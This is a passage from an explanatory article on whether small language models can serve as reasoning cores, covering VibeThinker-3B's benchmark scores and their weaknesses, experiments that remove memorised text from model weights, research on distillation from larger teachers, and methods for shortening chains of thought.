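4. They gathered correct solutions from each stage of the reinforcement learning, trained a single model on them, and finished with training in following instructions.

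The table compares some of the results with those of a general model of similar size and two much larger ones. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
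| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues explain these results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides abilities into two kinds. Solving problems with checkable answers mostly takes a few general procedures, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. Because these procedures work across many problems, training can compress them into a small core. Broad knowledge needs many parameters because a model has to cover a huge number of separate facts, concepts and rare situations. On this view, small models can specialise in reasoning, while large ones remain better suited to broad knowledge.

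### How strong is this evidence?

The researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing results like these, so those results can't also confirm it. A proper test would apply one post-training recipe to base models of several sizes and see whether scores on checkable problems stop rising with size while scores on factual questions keep rising.

The scores fit the hypothesis only loosely. VibeThinker trails Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7 points on GPQA Diamond, which Xu and colleagues treat as a test of knowledge. But it also trails by 20.2 points on OJBench, where the hypothesis would predict a small gap because a program can check every answer. Qwen3.5-4B has only slightly more parameters than VibeThinker and beats it by 6 points on GPQA Diamond, so VibeThinker's weakness in science must come partly from its specialised training, not just its size.

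It's also debatable whether GPQA Diamond measures knowledge at all. In his study of obscure facts, Li treated rapid progress on this benchmark as evidence that reasoning can be compressed. The questions probably require both knowledge and reasoning, so they are poor evidence for a clean division between the two.

AIME has the opposite problem. It is so easy that it doesn't separate the strongest models. It has 30 questions a year, so VibeThinker's lead of 2.6 percentage points over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to less than one question.

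The comparison between models may also be unfair. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker themselves but took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that these scores don't come from one shared test setup. He adds that the VibeThinker report doesn't isolate the effect of each training stage, so nobody can tell which stages produced the gains.

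VibeThinker may also have trained on some of the test problems, which is known as contamination. *MathArena*, a benchmark that tests models on contest problems as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. VibeThinker's base model is too old to have seen the 2026 problems, but those had been public for months when the finished model came out. The researchers removed training problems that shared runs of words with the tests, but this filter could still miss reworded copies, and the researchers had produced much of their training data by rewording existing problems.

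Their best answer to this concern is a test on programming contests held by the website LeetCode between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker made four attempts at each of 32 problems from eight contests, and 123 of the 128 attempts passed every hidden test. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that the contests took place after training ended, though it mistakenly describes the 128 attempts as 128 problems.

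The result makes it unlikely that VibeThinker's coding ability is mostly memorised answers, but it's less useful for ranking models. Four of the five failures came from a single contest. Seven of the 13 other models also failed exactly four times there, which suggests that most of the models failed the same hard problem. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model that beat VibeThinker on both standard programming tests, passed only 98 of its 128 attempts, so the ranking may depend a good deal on how the testers ran each model.

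VibeThinker's highest scores also take much more computation. In one mode, the model writes 32 solutions to each problem, extracts five key claims from each solution and tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the fraction of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one refuted claim counts for about a third as much as one with none. The model then gives the answer whose solutions have the most total weight. This raised its AIME score to 97.1 and its IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6. It added only 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, as one would expect if missing knowledge caused many of the errors.

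VibeThinker uses about 6 billion operations per token. DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 74 billion, assuming it activates as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. For answers of equal length, VibeThinker needs about a twelfth of the computation to generate one solution. Generating 32 solutions with VibeThinker takes about 2.6 times as much computation as generating one with DeepSeek V3.2, not counting the computation VibeThinker uses to check claims.

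Even if every score is accurate, VibeThinker is not a model without knowledge. Alibaba pretrained its base on a large body of text and code, and at 2 bits per parameter it could hold up to 750 megabytes of facts. VibeThinker also learned from reasoning written by stronger models. This doesn't undermine the claim that a small network can hold such reasoning, and Karpathy expected a core to come from a larger model anyway. But the result isn't evidence that a small model could have discovered the reasoning by itself.

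Contest problems with checkable answers also test only a narrow kind of reasoning. The mathematics tests grade only the final answer, so they don't show whether VibeThinker can write a sound proof. Many practical decisions have no answer that a program can verify, so the reinforcement learning that worked well on contest problems would be much harder to apply to them.

### Does reasoning depend on knowledge?

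Goedecke is enthusiastic about small models but doubts that anyone will separate pure reasoning from the facts people reason about. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after using it many times. If models work the same way, removing their knowledge of the examples might remove the technique too. VibeThinker doesn't test this, because its developers gave it many worked examples and never tried to remove any.

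He also suggests that reasoning itself may need many parameters. He cites research by Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts that a small network has no room for, the network will reason badly however many facts it can look up. VibeThinker is some evidence against this in mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about subjects where the relevant concepts are more numerous and less precise.

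Goedecke's remaining objection is that people may not want a small reasoner even if it works. Small models are now stronger than GPT-3.5, which people once said would be transformative if it ran on a phone. Yet he considers most of them toys, because users get much better results from large models online. That could limit how widely people use a reasoning core, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

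Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a model needs broad training to learn a narrow skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s had an odd or even number of 1s in certain positions. Four simple tasks each used a different set of four positions, and a composite task used all 16. Extra digits in the string indicated which task to do.

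The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks, and 27 learned the composite one. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, with the same total number of examples, and none learned it. A network trained on the mixture can learn the four simple tasks and combine their answers, without having to find a 16-position pattern all at once.

If language models are similar, a developer who trained a small model only on difficult reasoning could fail even though the model was large enough to reason well. Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is contrived and that some narrow systems, such as those in self-driving cars, don't need broad training. The experiment also concerns what a network needs to learn a skill, which may be more than it needs to keep it. So a developer might train a broad model first and then extract the useful part.

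Extraction was also difficult. The researchers trained networks on two composite skills, then tried to keep only the first by removing the neurons that mattered least to it. Often they could partly recover the second skill with a little more training, so some of the remaining neurons must have supported both. The overlap varied with each network's random starting point. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed unneeded groups of weights towards zero, they could remove the second skill completely. In these small networks, the entanglement came from ordinary training and wasn't necessary for the skills.

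The researchers also removed neurons from Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, and retrained the rest on Python code. Choosing the neurons at random worked about as well as choosing those that seemed least relevant to Python. Either no separate group of neurons holds the model's Python skills, or the researchers couldn't identify it with their measure of relevance. Even so, for a given model size and amount of data, shrinking the existing model this way gave better predictions of Python code than training or distilling a small model from scratch. They didn't test what the smaller models had lost outside Python.

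Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model is a collection of many task-specific circuits, a developer could copy the ones needed for a particular subject. If its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model might never be as strong as a general one. The reverse is probably true for a reasoning core, which is meant to work on any subject, because a single algorithm could fit in a small model but a huge collection of circuits could not.

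### Removing memorised text from the weights

A more direct approach is to remove memorised material from a trained model and see whether it can still reason. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Their method relies on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights ruins the recitation. But those directions differ between passages, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that help with many kinds of text keep a noticeable curvature on average. The researchers estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They then removed the flattest components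 from parts of three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, keeping those that accounted for 60% of the total curvature in those parts.

After the edit, the model could complete 3.4% of a set of memorised passages word for word, down from 99.9%. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on various kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
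| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These results are encouraging for the idea of a reasoning core, since logic survived an edit that removed most of the recitation and some of the factual recall. The edit also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8, which means it would need about 6% more bits to encode the text. So at least on these tests, a model can compress text less well and still reason logically.

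The edit also harmed the model's arithmetic. In one example, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original to work out how many sheep three cities had, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may do arithmetic with precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely calls for. Such mechanisms would look flat on average even though they aren't memories. If the second explanation is right, the method removes rarely used skills along with memorised text.

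Either way, the VibeThinker hypothesis draws the line between reasoning and memory in the wrong place. Contest mathematics is VibeThinker's best subject, but it depends on arithmetic, which was more fragile in OLMo2 than factual recall. A core could send its arithmetic to a calculator, but a long solution contains many small calculations, and stopping for each one would be slow.

Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarest ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This is roughly the division Karpathy wants, with common knowledge kept in the model and obscure facts left out.

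The logic scores need some caution because they count only final answers. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model gets the right answer on a true-or-false expression that the original model got wrong. But it does so by chance, after evaluating one part incorrectly and grouping the parts in the wrong order.

The edit also left the weight matrices at their original size, so the experiment doesn't show that a network without the memorised material could work with fewer parameters. The researchers mention smaller models that specialise in reasoning as a question for future work. They also don't claim to have erased the memories permanently, since further training might bring some of them back.

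### How far can looking things up replace stored knowledge?

The edited OLMo2 did much better on factual questions when it had a source text to read, which suggests that a model can lose facts and still be able to use them when a text supplies them. Karpathy has similarly noticed in ordinary use that a model answers questions about a book roughly correctly from memory, and much better when given the relevant chapter.

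Patel suggested that models may find text in their context much easier to use than text from their training partly because they have far more memory for it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times the space its weights provide per token of training text.

Looking things up can also save computation. A dense 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token answer from memory. A 3-billion-parameter model needs 6 trillion to write the answer, plus 6 trillion for every 1,000 tokens it reads first. With one 1,000-token source, it uses about a twelfth of the computation. It could read about 22,000 tokens, or around 30 pages, before it needed as much computation as the larger model, so a model that knew so little that it had to consult dozens of pages for each answer would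 save nothing. These figures ignore the computation needed for the search itself and for attending to earlier text. Goedecke puts the saving at several orders of magnitude, which is plausible if the small model reads only a short summary and is compared with a much larger model.

Finding the right source is harder than reading it. In the open-book tests, the researchers supplied the relevant text, but a model working alone would have to recognise what it didn't know and search for it. Karpathy assumes that a good core would recognise gaps in its knowledge, which seems reasonable for a date or a name. It's less clear how a model would search for a theorem it had never come across, or realise that an unfamiliar branch of chemistry was relevant to its problem. The GPQA paper describes its questions as "Google-proof", meaning that search alone doesn't help much. VibeThinker's low score on GPQA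 may reflect a lack of background understanding that a search engine couldn't easily supply.

We can't tell from VibeThinker how well a small reasoner would do with a search tool because, as Raschka notes, its developers say they didn't train it to use tools. To test Karpathy's full proposal, researchers would have to train a similar model to use tools and compare it with much larger models on questions that need both reasoning and unfamiliar facts.

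## What does a small model learn from a larger one?

VibeThinker-3B learned from solutions written by stronger models, and Karpathy expects developers to make a reasoning core in much the same way. Distillation can clearly raise a small model's scores. The small model may acquire new reasoning abilities, or it may learn to make better use of what it already had from pretraining. If the second explanation is right, developers can't distill reasoning into just any network of the right size, because the network needs good pretraining first.

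### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small network, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger network, the teacher, gave to every possible answer.

To see why this helps, suppose a text reads "She fed the" and the next token must be "cat", "dog" or "car". The teacher gives these probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, while the untrained student gives each of them one third. In this copy of the text, the next word happens to be "cat". Training pushes the student's score for each token up or down in proportion to the difference between the target and the student's current probability:

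| Token | Push from the text alone | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| cat | +0.67 | +0.37 |
| dog | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| car | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Training on the text alone pushes "dog" and "car" down equally. The teacher's probabilities push "car" down about six times as hard as "dog", so a single example shows the student that people feed dogs but not cars. Without a teacher, the student would need many similar sentences to learn this, since "dog" would follow in only about a quarter of them and "car" in one out of 50.

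The loss at each position is

−Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

where the sum covers every token a in the vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but gives the token that actually occurred a probability of 1 and all others 0.

When a teacher is very confident, its small probabilities hardly affect the loss, even though they contain useful information. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature, T, in the formula that turns a network's raw scores z into probabilities:

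p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. The student trains at the same temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74.

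They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. This is unusually clear evidence that a teacher can teach a student something missing from the student's own examples, though recognising a digit is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem.

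### Learning from solutions and from scored attempts

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's full output, which for Llama 3 would be 128,000 numbers per token. A simpler method is to collect solutions the teacher has written and fine-tune the student on them. The loss for a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

−Σ log p_student(y_t | problem, y₁ … y_{t−1})

A student model can be trained on text written by the teacher, using the same loss as in pretraining. The text gives the student only one token at each position, rather than the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but it includes all the intermediate steps that a bare answer leaves out. Developers can also discard any solution that reaches the wrong answer.

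The drawback is that the student trains only on the teacher's text. When it later generates text on its own and makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a situation its training didn't cover.

On-policy distillation addresses this problem. The student attempts a problem itself, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for every token of the attempt. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write the loss as

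Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a) × log( p_t(a) / q_t(a) )

where p_t and q_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. The most common version looks only at the token the student chose and charges it log p − log q. In the earlier example, a student that wrote "car" would pay ln(0.33 / 0.02), or about 2.8. It would pay 0.2 for "dog" and −0.7 for "cat", which amounts to a reward.

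On-policy distillation scores every token, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives a single reward for a whole attempt. Distillation therefore takes little computation for the amount of guidance it provides. Li, Zuo and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. The company Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's recipe with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning takes.

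### When is a teacher worth the cost?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what a teacher adds during pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web pages, using the first method, matching probabilities. They found that they could predict a student's loss to within about 1% from this formula:

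L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, L_T is the teacher's, N is the student's parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The part in brackets resembles the Chinchilla formula, and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g represents how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

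Here L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants.

The formula shows why a better teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Improving the teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because a better teacher makes finer distinctions that the student can't reproduce. If a new teacher's loss is 0.10 lower than the old one's but g is 0.15 higher, the student's loss rises by 0.05.

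The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues consider this a special case that holds when the teachers have the best balance of parameters and data for their training budgets.

Running the teacher also takes computation. It takes a third as much per parameter as training does, but the teacher is usually much larger than the student. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher guides a 3-billion-parameter student through a trillion tokens, running the teacher takes nearly eight times as much computation as training the student. With the same total computation, the developer could train the student without a teacher on almost 9 trillion tokens. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities, several students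 can train on them without running the teacher again.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under several assumptions about how much of the teacher's computation to count. If none of it counts, distillation gives a lower loss up to a certain amount of computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation therefore makes most sense when the teacher already exists, or when its developer also wants it for other purposes.

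The study also found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data and computation. So for predicting web text, a teacher gets a small network to a given level sooner but doesn't raise the limit on what it can learn. This result may understate a teacher's value for reasoning because, unlike web text, careful worked solutions to hard problems are scarce, and a strong teacher can write hundreds of thousands of them.

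### Do compressed models have a higher density?

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the Densing Law, found that shrinking a large model usually doesn't raise its capability density, though it should if the model's abilities take up less space than its weights do. They examined five models pruned or distilled from larger ones: two small Llama 3.2 models and a 4-billion-parameter "Minitron", all derived from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and two small Gemma 2 models distilled from the 27-billion-parameter version. Only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the other four had too little training after they were shrunk.

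This seems to conflict with reports, which Busbridge and colleagues cite, that distillation improved the Gemma and Minitron models. But the two comparisons are different. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model, giving it a density of 2. A distilled 4-billion-parameter version performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model, so its density is 1.5. If the same developer could only have reached a density of 1.25 by training a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch, distillation was worthwhile even though density fell. (The reports aren't unanimous either, since Busbridge and colleagues also cite one that found distillation made models worse.)

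Five models from 2024 are a small sample, and too little training is a problem developers can fix. The finding is also limited to base models. It probably still holds for quick compression of a base model, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a small model learns from a reasoning model's solutions, where gains in capability per parameter have been much larger.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a 671-billion-parameter model to reason at length, then fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with the large one. To test whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher, the researchers also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps.

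| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distillation | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | None of this kind | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

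Distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin at 32 billion parameters. Even the 7-billion-parameter student scored higher on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, which tests contest mathematics, but far below it on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. VibeThinker later showed the same contrast.

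Reinforcement learning was even less successful on smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts didn't improve meaningfully on AIME, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But size can't be the only reason, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

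The comparison leaves out the work of training the teacher. Before a student could copy a working way of reasoning, DeepSeek had to find one, which it did by using reinforcement learning on a very large model. The paper concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

A later paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation on Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though at least some of the teachers were small models far weaker than DeepSeek-R1. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, and VibeThinker-3B's training used both.

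### How many examples does a student need?

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, got strong results in contest mathematics by fine-tuning an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about a thousand carefully chosen solutions. If the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text in Llama 3's pretraining. So little text probably taught the model to work at length with mathematics it already knew, rather than much new mathematics.

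If that is right, the same approach should work less well on models that know less, and it does. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from a reasoning model that wrote long, reflective chains of thought, and the other from an ordinary model of the same size that wrote short ones. The table shows the fine-tuned Qwen models' average scores on five mathematics tests.

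| Student's parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Any single difference in this table is unreliable, because each model answered each question only once and some of the tests are short. Two AIME questions account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that the 3-billion-parameter model lost. But the trend is consistent, and the Llama models show it too.

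Very small students also learned better from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but this effect was gone in students with 3 billion parameters. Training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

Li, Yue and colleagues think small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. In support of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long solutions than a general model of the same size.

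Newer results suggest that small models can learn long reasoning. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from about a hundred times as many examples and reached 83.9% on a set of competition problems. VibeThinker-3B also learned from long solutions. But small models seem to need far more examples and better preparation than large ones do.

### Why a stronger teacher sometimes adds nothing

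Li, Zuo and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model from each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. One teacher was a standard instruction-tuned model, and the other was a base model further trained only with reinforcement learning. The student learned more from the second teacher, whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. In training with the first teacher, the overlap eventually caught up, but the student's scores remained lower.

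They then tested two 7-billion-parameter teachers with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. DeepSeek had also distilled the first teacher from R1. It scored higher than the student because it was larger, but the student gained little from it. The second teacher was the first after more reinforcement learning. The student gained much more from this teacher and also closed a larger fraction of the gap between their scores.

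The most surprising result came from running distillation backwards. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning to imitate its own earlier version, and it lost all of its gains. When they used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead, the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had.

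Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method transfers patterns of thinking, not the teacher's overall strength. The two DeepSeek models differed in size but had trained on the same kind of data, so they apparently gave nearly the same feedback on the student's attempts, and the student didn't learn what made the larger one better. These experiments used small models and mathematics contests, so the results may not apply to every subject.

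When this method succeeds, it involves fairly few tokens. In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens had 97–99% of the total probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on all the likely ones. In failed runs, the overlap hardly changed. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's solutions first could make some of the failed runs succeed.

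Researchers still disagree about why on-policy distillation fails. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs in which training stalls while the student still differs substantially from the teacher. It lists several explanations from earlier work, including poorly matched models and a teacher that gives unreliable feedback on text it would never have generated. Li, Zuo and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation, since the teacher's scores became less reliable further into a long attempt. That could be a serious problem for tasks that take many thousands of tokens.

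### New ability or better access?

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues warned that imitation was mostly superficial. They fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. DeepSeek's results show that this warning does not hold in general. Its distilled models improved enormously on AIME, where only the final answer counts and a confident style doesn't help. They were trained on long worked solutions, while the earlier models had mostly seen finished answers.

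Style still seems to be part of what students learn. Li, Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long solutions most changed the rank of tokens such as "wait", "but" and "let". These words also have a function in a chain of thought. "Wait", for example, often comes just before the model checks a step, so a model that learns to write it in the right places may also learn to catch its own mistakes.

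*ReJump* (2025) found something similar in the structure of the reasoning, where distilled models usually resembled their teachers more than their own base models. They got more problems right because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, even though a smaller fraction of those solutions succeeded. For example, six independent attempts that each have a 20% chance of success produce at least one correct solution 74% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt with a 30% chance. The model still has to recognise a correct solution, and it uses many more tokens.

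Persistence of this kind could come entirely from better use of existing skills. One way to test for new ability is to let the base model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the base model never succeeds and the trained model does, training has probably added a new ability.

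*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with enough tries. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 tries each. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

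Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. Distilled models could often solve problems that their base models couldn't, even with many tries. This is the best direct evidence that a teacher can add reasoning ability as well as make existing ability more reliable. It isn't conclusive, because a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts would look impossible after a thousand. But a method that the base model finds so rarely is useless, so for practical purposes the distilled model has gained a new ability.

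How much a student gains still depends heavily on the skills and knowledge it already has. DeepSeek's students all learned from the same 800,000 examples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama one. The evidence suggests that distillation mainly transfers ways of working, such as trying alternatives and checking steps, which the student applies to what it learned in its own pretraining. It also suggests that, with enough examples, the student can learn methods it would almost never have found alone. Developers can therefore copy a large model's way of reasoning into a small one fairly cheaply, but only if they have already pretrained the small one well.

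## Can the reasoning itself be made shorter?

Reasoning models write far more than they need to. On mathematics tests, several methods have cut the chain of thought by about half with little or no loss of accuracy. Shorter reasoning especially helps small models, because a long chain of thought can cancel out the compute saved by having few parameters. Most of the reduction seems to come from removing repetition and unnecessary checks rather than from finding better ways to solve problems. Models also become less accurate if developers shorten their reasoning too far.

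### What a long chain of thought costs

At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with a tenth of the active parameters saves no computation if it writes ten times as many tokens. In an example from *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026), solving 8x + 9 = 23 takes an ordinary language model about 50 tokens and can take a reasoning model over 1,000. If the reasoning model had 7 billion active parameters, writing 1,000 tokens would take 14 trillion operations, as many as a model with 140 billion would need to write 50.

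The table applies the same rule to two hypothetical models that both solve a harder problem.

| Model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30,000 | 180 trillion |
| 3 billion parameters, chain cut by half | 15,000 | 90 trillion |
| 30 billion parameters | 3,000 | 180 trillion |
| 30 billion parameters, chain cut by half | 1,500 | 90 trillion |

Shorter reasoning reduces the computation both models need, but it favours the small model only if a larger share of that model's reasoning can be cut. Feng and colleagues' method cut slightly more from the larger model, removing 56% of the tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model's answers and 47% from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

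The rule understates the savings for very long chains, because attending to earlier text takes more computation as the chain grows. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, halving a 60,000-token chain would save about 62% of the computation. It would also halve the chain's peak working memory.

### Asking for brevity

Users can simply tell a model to be brief. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, instructed models to answer without articles, prepositions and similar words, and calculated the cost of each answer as

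input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The instruction made three of the four commercial models tested between 1.4 and 2.4 times cheaper on average. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 became cheaper on only two of five benchmarks, because most of its bill was for hidden reasoning that the instruction didn't shorten. The savings were largest on questions with a one-word or one-letter answer, where there was little reasoning to preserve.

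Shortening the question instead of the answer usually backfired. With the same kinds of words removed from the question, GPT-5.4 read 15 fewer tokens but wrote 18 more, and its cost rose by 15%.

Asking for brevity works poorly on long chains of thought too. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, report that asking a model to be concise cut tokens by 11% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. On AIME 2024, it made the answers 7% longer.

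### Cutting out predictable steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues looked for a way to identify the steps a model could do without. They split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and measured how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote it:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

where the sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, H is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, H is only 0.08 bits. The entropy of a step is the sum over its tokens, so a step has low entropy if the model could easily predict what it was about to write.

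The researchers prove that the information a step adds about the answer, beyond what the other steps provide, can't exceed the step's own entropy. But a step can be useful without adding information in this sense. For example, the product of two large numbers is fully determined by those numbers, but a model that uses the product later may benefit from having written it down.

They tested the idea by replacing steps with a "skipped" marker and having the model answer from what was left. On 50 problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was as accurate with 80% of its lowest-entropy steps removed as with the full chain. These steps were shorter than average and made up about 40% of the tokens. When they removed the highest-entropy steps instead, accuracy fell immediately, and once more than 40% were gone, the model did worse than with no chain of thought.

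Among the tests that removed 80% of the steps, the largest saving was for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024. The table also shows what happened when the researchers removed more:

| Lowest-entropy steps removed | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,244 | 79.1% |
| 80% | 9,544 | 74.1% |
| 90% | 7,524 | 70.4% |
| All reasoning removed | – | 62.1% |

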